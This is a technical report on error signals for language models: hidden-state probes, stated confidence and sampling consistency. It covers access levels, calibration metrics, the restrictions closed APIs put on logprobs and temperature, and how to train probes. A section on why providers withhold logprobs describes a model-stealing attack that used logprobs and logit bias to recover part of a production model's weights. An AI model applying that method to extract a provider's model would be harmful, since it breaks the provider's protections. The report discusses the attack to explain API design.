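# Detecting Language Model Errors with Probes, Stated Confidence or Repeated Sampling: Access, Cost and Delay

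## The three error signals and the people who use them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers whether or not the content is true. Researchers call the plausible but false answers hallucinations. Someone with an answer key can count them, but usually there is no key, because people ask deployed models questions their operators have never seen. Researchers have therefore developed error signals, which are numbers meant to be higher, or for some signals lower, when an answer is more likely to be wrong.

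The three signals have very different requirements. A probe is a small classifier that uses numbers computed inside the model to predict whether its answer is correct. Verbalized confidence is a probability or rating that the model writes to indicate how likely its answer is to be correct. Sampling consistency is the degree to which several answers to the same question agree. None of the three involves checking the answer against outside evidence, so each can miss an error that the model learned in training and repeats every time.

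### How a model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the model runs tokens through a stack of layers and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, for each token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models with 32 layers each and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

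A language model answers in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer (*VPP*, 2026). In the second, called decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, with one forward pass for each. *PrefillShare* (2026) describes decode as a recursion in which each pass takes in only the previous token and a cache of intermediate results from everything before it. A 30-token answer therefore needs one prefill pass and 29 decode passes. The length of the prompt mostly determines the wait for the first token, and the length of the answer determines how long the rest takes.

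At each step the software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Because of the random draws, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.36. Software usually stores the probabilities as logarithms (logprobs), which it adds instead of multiplying.

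Writing one token at a time also causes errors. In Azaria and Mitchell's example, a model is likely to start a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest" because Pluto used to be the smallest planet. Few true endings can follow those words, and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false.

### One question, three signals

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) illustrated their method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* with the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" Suppose a model answers "James Monroe" when the correct answer is Thomas Jefferson. The invented figures below show roughly what each signal would be based on.

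A probe takes a hidden state as input, such as the 4,096 numbers that layer 20 computed at the last token of "James Monroe". It uses them to estimate the probability that the answer is correct, which might be 30% if similar patterns in its training examples usually came with wrong answers. A probe can also use the hidden state at the last token of the question, so it can warn of a likely error before the model has written anything.

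For verbalized confidence, the user asks the model how sure it is, and it writes "85%". Here the signal fails.

For sampling consistency, the user asks the model the same question ten more times with random sampling turned on. The model answers "Thomas Jefferson" four times, "Jefferson" once, "James Monroe" three times and "John Adams" twice. Only three of the ten samples match the original answer, which is a reason for doubt. Comparing strings would count "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" as different answers. Semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement, avoids this by first grouping samples that mean the same thing.

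On another question the results could easily reverse. A model that gives the same popular misconception ten times out of ten has perfect consistency.

Researchers developed all of these methods within about a year. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Lin, Hilton and Evans, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence level with its answers to arithmetic problems. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Azaria and Mitchell trained a small classifier on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones.

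### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

The signals a person can use depend on their access to the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, sorts the methods by the access they need. Black-box access provides only text. Gray-box access adds token probabilities. White-box access includes the hidden states or the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Verbalized confidence and sampling consistency need only black-box access, while a probe needs white-box access. Other detectors are designed for gray-box access. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, built one because the developers of frontier models do not provide hidden states.

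The same method can require different levels of access depending on how it is computed. Kuhn and colleagues' original version of semantic entropy is gray-box because it uses token likelihoods. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compute it by counting how many samples fall into each group, which requires only the text.

The labels also vary between papers. Bouchard and Chauhan use "white-box" for methods that need token probabilities, as does the survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026). *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, classes token-probability scores as "black box". The auditing literature reserves "white-box" for fuller access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024)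 use it for full access, including weights, gradients and the ability to fine-tune, so an auditor who sees only some activations has "grey-box" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) follow that usage in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Work | Token probabilities | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | gray-box | white-box |
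| *The Origins of Stochasticity* | white-box | white-box |
| *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* | black-box | white-box |
| Casper and colleagues | gray-box | gray-box if partial, white-box with full access |
| Charnock and colleagues | gray-box | gray-box if partial, white-box with full access |

It therefore helps to check whether a "white-box detector" needs hidden states or only logprobs, because this can determine whether a customer of a commercial service can use it. The rest of this report uses the terms as Li and colleagues define them.

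### Four kinds of user

A model's developer, such as OpenAI or Google, holds the weights and can use all three signals. It can also retrain the model, for instance to state its confidence more accurately.

A host of open weights runs a model that someone else trained and published, such as a Llama or Qwen model, on machines it controls, so it can also read hidden states. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) notes that white-box methods are typically feasible only where the model runs locally. Access depends on controlling the running software, so a firm that rents an open model from a hosting service gets only what the service passes on.

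A customer of a closed API sends text to the vendor's servers and gets text back, along with logprobs if the vendor returns them. The customer can still use stated confidence and repeated sampling, though both require extra tokens.

An external auditor examines someone else's model on behalf of a regulator, the public or the developer itself, and must negotiate for access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe increasing levels of access, starting with output text, then log-probabilities, then the hidden layers from last to first. Companies resist granting the deeper levels, citing trade secrets and privacy. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators often get only black-box access and have days rather than weeks to work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying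 what that means in practice.

### Measuring a signal: ranking and calibration

The usual measure of an error signal is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one. For example, a signal might give two wrong answers risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, the signal orders five properly. The exception is the wrong answer scored 0.4, which ranks below the correct answer scored 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

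AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave it at 0.83 but change the probabilities they express. Calibration is how well scores match actual accuracy when read as probabilities. As Lin and colleagues describe it, when a calibrated model assigns 90% to its answers, 90% of them are correct. If a model writes "85%" beside 200 answers and 170 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 120 are correct, the real rate is 60% and the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Researchers commonly summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, which they compute by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Recalibration uses labelled examples to adjust the raw scores to match actual accuracy.

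Calibration alone is not very useful for detecting errors. A model that is right on 80% of questions and writes "80%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. An "85%" on a correct answer scores (1 − 0.85)², about 0.02. The same "85%" on the wrong answer "James Monroe" scores about 0.72. Stating "50%" every time scores 0.25, whether the answers are right or wrong.

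Kadavath and colleagues report a classifier whose AUROC improved on a new task while its Brier score worsened. They trained it only on trivia questions, to predict which questions a 52-billion-parameter model could answer. On held-out trivia, its AUROC was 0.864 and its Brier score 0.151. On arithmetic, they were 0.928 and 0.194. On a story-completion task, the classifier gave almost every item a low score, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

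Brier scores are hard to compare across tasks because a method can score well without detecting errors when errors are rare. If 5% of answers are wrong, stating 95% confidence every time scores 0.0475. A fair evaluation compares a method's score with the score of that constant guess on the same task.

### Thresholds and base rates

To act on a signal, a user needs a threshold, the score at which the system raises an alarm. On the five answers above, a threshold of 0.5 raises alarms for the scores 0.9 and 0.6. That catches one of the two wrong answers (a detection rate of 50%) and wrongly flags one of the three correct ones (a false-alarm rate of 33%). Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm and keeps detection at 50%. Lowering it to 0.35 catches both errors but brings back the false alarm. When scores measure confidence, the system raises an alarm below the threshold instead.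 The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a running system has to use one.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A signal that detects 80% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of correct ones would flag 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, so about 30% of its alarms would be right. If 30% of the answers were wrong, the same signal at the same threshold would flag 240 wrong answers and 70 correct ones, and about 77% of its alarms would be right, even though its detection rate and AUROC have not changed.

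Alarms may still be useful when seven in ten are false. Only 10 of the 865 answers without an alarm are wrong, an error rate of 1.2% compared with 5% for all 1,000 answers, and a person or a more expensive check has to look at only the other 135. But that is too many false alarms if every alarm blocks an answer that a customer is waiting for.

Published accuracy figures often come from test sets with far more errors than this. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier labelled 71% to 83% of sentences correctly, depending on the model, on tests in which half the sentences were false. If it labelled 83% of both true and false sentences correctly, only about one alarm in five would mark a real error at a 5% error rate.

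Some researchers therefore report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where precision is the share of alarms that are right. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* uses it as the more sensitive measure of performance on hallucinations. A signal that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the error rate, so an AUPRC of 0.30 is no better than chance when 30% of answers are wrong, but six times the chance level when 5% are.

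## Finding out which signals your access allows

A signal's AUROC matters only if you can obtain the signal. Which signals you can obtain depends on whether you have six things: the text of the answer, repeated calls with the same question, control over how randomly the model samples, token probabilities, hidden states, and labelled data. You can make labelled data yourself, for example by having staff mark a few hundred answers as correct or wrong. Access to the other five depends on whoever runs the model.

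| Signal | What it needs | Developer | Host of open weights | Customer of a closed API | External auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | text | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sampling consistency | text and repeated calls; temperature control helps | yes | yes | yes, but without temperature control on the newest models | yes, within the agreed number of calls |
| Scores from token probabilities | token probabilities | yes | yes | only on some older models | if the developer agrees |
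| Semantic entropy, original version | repeated calls and token probabilities | yes | yes | only on some older models | if the developer agrees |
| Probe | hidden states and labelled data | yes | yes | no | if the developer agrees |

Only the probe needs labelled data from the start. The other signals can rank answers without labels, though a user still needs some labels to choose a threshold or recalibrate the scores.

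The customer column is the least stable. Providers decide what their APIs return, and they tightened their rules during 2026.

### What the leading closed APIs allow

Three settings traditionally control the randomness of sampling. Temperature makes the choice among possible next tokens more or less random. Top_p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 0.9. Top_k limits it to a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

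According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, customers should leave out all three on Claude Fable 5.2, and the API returns an error for some values. The model decides when and how much to reason before it answers. Customers can choose among five effort levels, but the API returns an error if they try to turn reasoning off or set a fixed reasoning budget. They also cannot prefill the reply, which means supplying its opening words for the model to continue. This is unrelated to the prefill phase, in which a model reads its prompt. Anthropic lists no setting for token probabilities.

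Claude returns its reasoning in signed "thinking blocks", which can be empty. The customer has to return them unchanged in later turns. Anthropic's safety classifiers can also decline a request for several reasons, including "reasoning_extraction". A customer therefore cannot count on reading the raw reasoning.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, requests to either model must omit temperature, top_p, logprobs and top_logprobs, which returns the most likely tokens at each position. Customers who had set reasoning to "none" or "minimal" must change it to "low". The API can return the reasoning in encrypted form, which customers can send back in later turns but cannot read.

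OpenAI's API used to reject logprobs requests when a model was reasoning, but it accepted them on some GPT-5 versions when reasoning was set to "none". That setting was the default on GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, and a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows that it also allowed temperature and top_p. OpenAI kept "none" as an option on GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. It dropped the option in September with GPT-6 Astra, which also lacks logprobs and custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Users can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Sol either.

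Customers may still be able to get several answers from one OpenAI call. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes an option, n, that sets the number of answers from 1 to 128, and OpenAI bills for the tokens in all of them. OpenAI does not list n among the settings to remove for GPT-6.2, but it warns that support differs between models.

Google has gone further. For Gemini 4, Google Cloud tells customers to remove temperature, top_p, top_k, prefilled replies and any candidate_count above 1, which was Google's equivalent of n. The lowest reasoning level is "low", and the older "minimal" setting returns an error. Temperature may still be available in some places, since Neon, a company whose gateway passes requests on to Gemini, lists it as supported for Gemini 4 Argon on one of its endpoints.

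Google used to promote logprobs, and its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* is a step-by-step guide to them. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes an option that returns the log-probabilities of the top candidate tokens at each step. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that the option had worked until that day and now returned an error on two preview models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was deliberate. The reply was that logprobs are "no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this is intended. Google's instructions for moving to Gemini 4 do not restore the option, so customers should plan without it.

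| Setting | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top_p | omit; some values return an error | not supported | Google advises removing them |
| Several answers in one call | no option listed | up to 128, if the model supports the option | no |
| Token probabilities | no option listed | not supported | no option listed; withdrawn in Gemini 3 |
| Reasoning turned off | no | no | no |
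| Reasoning returned to the customer | signed blocks, sometimes empty | encrypted | signatures to send back |

Customers who need logprobs can still use some older models, but OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. It has not announced shutdown dates for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. J_Kvt found that logprobs still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but another user reported that they had stopped working on the 2.5 models too. Since September 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models to customers who had already used them (Google, 2026).

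### Checking an API with test calls

An API can accept a request for logprobs and return none. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users compared several ways of requesting them from OpenAI. Requests to GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 that contained only top_logprobs were reported as successful but returned no probabilities. Requests that used the "include" option did return them. Asking for two or more alternatives per token caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1, although a later request to GPT-5.4 for 20 alternatives succeeded.

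Another user wanted to use logprobs as a confidence signal for classification labels. The user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the API returned an empty list whenever the request also required the answer in a fixed JSON format. This is inconvenient because developers often use JSON for classification.

Even when an API returns token probabilities, they may belong to the wrong token. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a user asked the model to score a text from 1 to 10. The model answered 8, but the returned list gave "8" a probability of about one in 100 billion and "7" a much higher one. The listed probabilities added up to less than two in 100 million, so almost all the probability must have been on a token missing from the list. These numbers therefore do not show how sure the model was of its 8.

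A short test can catch most of these problems:

1. Request logprobs in the same format the finished system will use. Check that the list is not empty, that it has one entry for each token of the answer, and that each entry matches the token that the model wrote.
2. Where the API accepts a temperature, ask a question with many possible answers, such as "Name an animal", 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at a high temperature. If the answers vary equally in both sets, the API is probably ignoring the setting.
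3. Repeat both checks whenever the provider updates the model.

The second check matters because a success code does not prove that the setting had any effect. One user in the GPT-5.2 thread said that the API had earlier rejected any top_p except 0.98, and could not tell whether OpenAI had since begun to apply temperature and top_p or was discarding them.

### What the restrictions do to each signal

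**Sampling without temperature control.** At each step a model computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. With temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose a model has three possible one-token answers, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Two samples would agree 46% of the time at temperature 1, 65% at 0.5 and 37% at 2, though the scores inside the model are identical.

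When the provider fixes the temperature, samples still vary, but the customer cannot choose by how much. If ten samples agree, the customer cannot raise the temperature to see whether the model had other likely answers. The customer also cannot request a temperature-0 answer to compare the samples with, and may have to use the most common sample instead. If the provider changes its sampling settings, agreement rates will shift and an old threshold may stop working, even if the model is wrong just as often.

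Google Cloud recommends a system instruction with explicit rules for customers who want more predictable output, but this gives them no numerical setting to adjust. Reasoning effort is the main control left, and customers should keep it constant across samples. Leaving it out is risky when switching models because the defaults can differ. Anthropic's default is "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5 and "high" on Claude Fable 5.2.

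**One answer per call.** Without `n` or `candidate_count`, which request several answers in one call, a customer can still sample by sending the same question ten times. The API then processes the prompt for each call, which affects price more than accuracy.

**Token probabilities with hidden reasoning.** Even where a provider returns logprobs for a reasoning model, they would cover at most the visible answer. The option that OpenAI offers in its newer interface returns logprobs with the model's messages, while the reasoning is separate and encrypted. This makes the numbers much less useful. If r is a piece of reasoning and a is an answer, the overall probability of the answer is

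p(a) = Σ p(r) · p(a | r),

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might have written. Logprobs on the visible answer give only p(a | r), for the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to write.

For the question about the third president, suppose three in ten runs of the reasoning conclude that the answer is James Monroe, and the model then writes that name with probability 0.99. The logprobs would indicate near certainty, but the overall probability of that answer is only about 0.3. Repeated sampling can detect this because each sample includes new reasoning. Token probabilities for the reasoning would not solve the problem, since many different chains of words can lead to the same conclusion.

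**Verbalized confidence** is available under all the restrictions, but collecting it takes more care. Without prefilling, customers cannot start the reply with "Confidence:" to make the model fill in a number. They can request a fixed output format instead, although Anthropic does not offer that on Claude Fable 5.2 to organisations that manage their own encryption keys. Reasoning counts toward the output limit, so a customer who sets a very low limit because the reply is one number may get no text. At medium effort or above, asking the model in the prompt not to deliberate does not prevent this. Anthropic recommends lowering the effort level instead.

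Some customers ask the model for its confidence in a second turn, after it has answered. That works if they only add this request to the conversation. If they also edit an earlier message, for instance to give the model a different answer to judge, and send back the old thinking blocks, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error by default. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI drops the earlier reasoning after such edits. Customers can avoid both problems by starting a new conversation with the original question and the answer as plain text, but the model then judges the answer without the reasoning behind it.

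When an auditor replays a customer's saved Claude conversations, new samples may differ from the original answer partly because the earlier reasoning is missing. Claude Fable 5.2's thinking blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked account. The API drops blocks from other accounts, and the request still succeeds.

**Probes.** None of the three providers offers customers hidden states through these APIs, so customers cannot probe the closed model directly. They can instead feed the closed model's text to an open model and probe the open model's activations.

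### Why providers withhold these numbers

The reasons differ for each kind of information. On sampling settings, Google Cloud says that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results", which is a claim about the quality of single answers. A customer who wants several different answers to detect errors may prefer settings that make each answer slightly worse.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could use token probabilities to copy part of a model. The last step of a forward pass multiplies the final hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, by a matrix W. The result, z = Wh, contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so all possible score vectors lie in a d-dimensional space. An attacker who collects more than d of these vectors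 can work out d and recover W up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix.

OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five likeliest tokens. "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes a way around this limit using logit bias, a setting that raises the scores of chosen tokens and so can bring any token into the top five. For under $20, the researchers recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, and found that the hidden dimension, d, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

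The equation also means that a full set of token scores can reveal nearly as much as the final hidden state. If the columns of W are independent, you can rewrite any linear probe on h as a linear function of z. A company that wants to keep hidden states private therefore has good reason not to publish full scores.

The attack is a weaker reason to withhold all logprobs, because an error signal can work with one number for each token the model wrote, far less than the attack needed. OpenAI continued to return logprobs for several models after 2024, and its changelog gave no reason for removing them from GPT-6 Astra. The change may follow from OpenAI's older rule against logprobs on reasoning models, since GPT-6 Astra cannot run without reasoning.

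When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it said it hid the model's raw reasoning because of user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning. It did not want to train the reasoning to comply with its policies, because that could make it less useful for monitoring, and it did not want to show users unfiltered reasoning.

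### The open-weight alternative

Someone who runs an open-weight model avoids almost all of these limits. They can set any temperature, draw as many samples as the hardware allows, read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and save the hidden state from any layer. If the model reasons before answering, they can also read the reasoning and its token probabilities. They decide when to change versions, so a vendor can't break their threshold or probe by updating or retiring the model.

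Developers who use an open model through a hosted API lose most of these benefits. For example, Google made Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models, available through its own API in April 2026, and developers who use it there have only the access that the API provides.

The main disadvantage of open models is that they are usually less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that the best open models had trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months on benchmarks. In October 2025 it estimated the average lag at about three months.

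A weaker model with a better error signal can be the safer choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model gets 80 of 1,000 answers wrong and sampling consistency catches half of those errors, leaving 40 undetected. An open model gets 120 wrong, but a probe combined with sampling catches 70% of them, leaving 36. That is slightly fewer undetected errors, but someone has to correct 84 flagged answers instead of 40, and false alarms add to the work. If the probe and sampling caught only 60% of the open model's errors, 48 would go undetected and the closed model would be better on both counts.

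## Training and running a probe

To train a probe, developers and hosts of open models collect questions, run the model on them, label each answer as correct or wrong, and record the hidden states. Then they fit a small classifier, choose a threshold for raising alarms, and connect the classifier to the software that serves the model. Fitting usually takes less than an hour, and labelling costs far more than fitting. Probes tend to fail on questions, inputs or model versions that the labelled answers did not cover.

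### Collecting questions and generating answers

The best training questions are ones real users have asked, because a probe works best on questions like those it was trained on. Public question sets, such as the trivia collection TriviaQA, take less work because they come with answer keys. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes for three open models on seven public sets, with 348 to 12,000 training questions each.

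The smallest set, 348 graduate-level science questions, gave mixed results. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of −0.01 with the model's actual success rate on each question, so they were useless. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.40. With 7,473 TriviaQA questions, it was 0.64 for both models. A few thousand questions is therefore a sensible target, though other factors also matter.

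The answers should come from the same model version and prompt format that will be used in service. One answer per question is usually enough. If you generate several, they should all go in the training data or all go in the test data. Otherwise the probe can score well on the test by recognising the question.

Published data sets do not always keep training and test examples apart. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited probes that monitor AI models for unsafe behaviour and found that 207 of the 969 requests in one public test set also appeared in its training set. The probe did just as well on the unseen requests, but confirming that required testing them separately.

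### Labelling the answers

When there is an answer key, software can compare the model's answer with it. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues scored short answers by the words they shared with the key and used GPT-4 to compare full-sentence answers with it. Without a key, people or a stronger model have to judge each answer. At two minutes per answer, one person would need about 167 hours to label 5,000. A judge model is faster, but it makes mistakes, and the probe learns from them.

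You also have to decide what the label describes. The simplest option is to label each answer as correct or incorrect. Yang and colleagues instead labelled each question with the model's success rate, measured as the share of correct answers among 100 samples. If half of a model's sampled answers to the question about the third president give the right name, the label is 0.5.

Their probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so it would give the same score whether the model went on to write "Thomas Jefferson" or "James Monroe". That score is useful for deciding whether to let the model answer at all. To judge a finished answer, it is better to label individual answers and read the hidden state after the answer.

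Generating and scoring 100 answers per question took up to 24 hours on one GPU for each question set. Yang and colleagues then trained probes for two of the sets with ten samples per question, which cut the compute needed to make the labels to a tenth. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better), computed against the model's success rate instead of a single outcome. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

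| Model | TriviaQA, 100 samples | TriviaQA, 10 samples | GSM8K, 100 samples | GSM8K, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.116 | 0.108 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The probes trained on ten samples did about as well, and on TriviaQA they did better for two of the three models. Ten samples give a poor estimate of the success rate for any single question. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate from 100 samples is usually within 10 percentage points, but the estimate from ten can be off by 31. The probes probably did well anyway because these errors are random and mostly cancel out when a probe learns from thousands of questions. By the same reasoning, one labelled answer per question may be enough if there are enough questions, but the experiment did not test this.

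### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues trained a probe without judging whether any answer was correct, using disagreement among sampled answers to make the labels. Repeated sampling is needed only during training, because the finished probe uses just the hidden state from a single answer.

For each training question, they generated one answer by always taking the most probable token, and stored a hidden state from it. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and grouped those that meant the same thing. A second model did the grouping by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. If p(k) is the share of samples in group k, the semantic entropy is

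H = −Σ p(k) log p(k).

In the third-president example, five of ten samples named Jefferson, three named Monroe and two named Adams. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Kossen and colleagues split these entropies into two classes, high and low, at the cut-off that minimised the squared distances from the class averages. For example, entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 1.9 would split between 0.5 and 1.6. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the class from the stored hidden state.

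Kossen and colleagues compared semantic entropy probes with probes trained on correctness labels. On the kinds of question used in training, their average AUROCs differed by less than 3 points (0.03), and which probe scored higher depended on the model. On new tasks, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 points higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than the truth of its answer, which depends on facts outside the model. A probe trained on correctness may also learn features specific to its training set, such as which subjects the model is bad at. Drawing ten samples for every new question still detected errors better than either probe.

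In another test, Llama-2-7B received a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although its training data contained no such passages. This suggests that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty and not just to the wording of the question.

These labels miss the same errors that sampling misses. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the question is labelled "low entropy", and the probe learns not to flag the answer. You still need some correctness labels to find out how often this happens and to set a threshold.

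### Recording the hidden states

A model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, so you have to choose which to use. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) defines two common positions: the last token before the model starts to write, and the last token of the answer, just before the marker that ends the text. A warning from the second position comes too late to avoid generating the answer, but Kossen and colleagues found that probes at this position predict semantic entropy slightly better.

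The best layer varies between models and tasks, so researchers usually test many layers on a separate set of answers. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict when an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) would fail. In their trials, they chose layer 14 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and layers 20 and 28 for two Qwen models. Kossen and colleagues found that the last layers worked well for short answers, while middle layers often did better for longer ones. They suggest that the last layers mostly reflect the next token, which in a long sentence may have little to do with whether the answer is right. Yang and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by averaging the vectors from all of them, which did best in their preliminary tests.

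Trying a probe on every layer takes little storage. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. For 5,000 answers, that is about 41 megabytes for one layer and 1.4 gigabytes for 33 vectors per answer, the number that Yang and colleagues used for Olmo. If the server did not save hidden states while the model was answering, you can get them by running each question and answer through the model again. This takes one forward pass per answer, because the model only reads the text.

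### Fitting the classifier

The usual classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Here w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … is the weighted sum. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a constant of 0.05. The weighted sum plus the constant would be 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.85, giving a probability of about 70% that the answer is wrong.

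Fitting means finding the weights and constant that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ wⱼ²,

where y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The first part is large when the classifier gives a low probability to what actually happened. The second is a penalty on large weights, and you choose its strength, λ. Without it, a classifier with 4,096 weights and 5,000 examples can fit accidental patterns in the training data.

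Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) measured this problem in *Grounding Probes*. When they trained probes on the full hidden states with a standard penalty, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. They then rescaled each number in the hidden state to the same average and spread, and compressed the vector to the 512 combinations of those numbers that varied most. The gap shrank to between 0.009 and 0.013. Tuning the penalty without compression worked about as well. After training, all of these steps combine into a single set of weights on the original hidden state, so the compression adds no computation when the probe runs.

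A more complicated classifier may not outperform a linear probe. Yang and colleagues tried small two-layer neural networks and found no improvement. Fitting a probe also takes little compute. Rathmayr and colleagues needed 14 to 50 minutes on one A100 GPU for 15,090 labelled responses, including the forward passes. The finished probe took up 4 to 11 megabytes.

### Setting a threshold

The threshold needs to be set on labelled answers that were not used to train the probe. A probe usually separates correct from incorrect answers better on its training data than on new data, so a threshold set on the training answers would produce more false alarms in use than expected.

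Suppose you want to be 95% confident that the probe falsely flags fewer than 5% of correct answers. You take m correct answers that the probe has not met, and set the threshold at the highest score among them, so that the probe flags none. If the real false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance of no false alarms in m independent answers would be 0.95ᵐ. That chance has to be at most 5%, so

m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95,

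which gives 59 correct answers. For a limit of 10%, replacing 0.95 with 0.9 gives 29. With only 23 correct answers, the best you can certify is 1 − 0.05^(1/23), or about 12%. Gao had exactly 23 in one experiment, so the probe could not get a threshold for either limit, although its AUROC was 0.87.

Stricter limits require more data. Ruan and colleagues used the same formula to limit how often they would stop agents that were going to succeed, and they needed 149 successful runs for a 2% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. These numbers do not depend on the quality of the probe.

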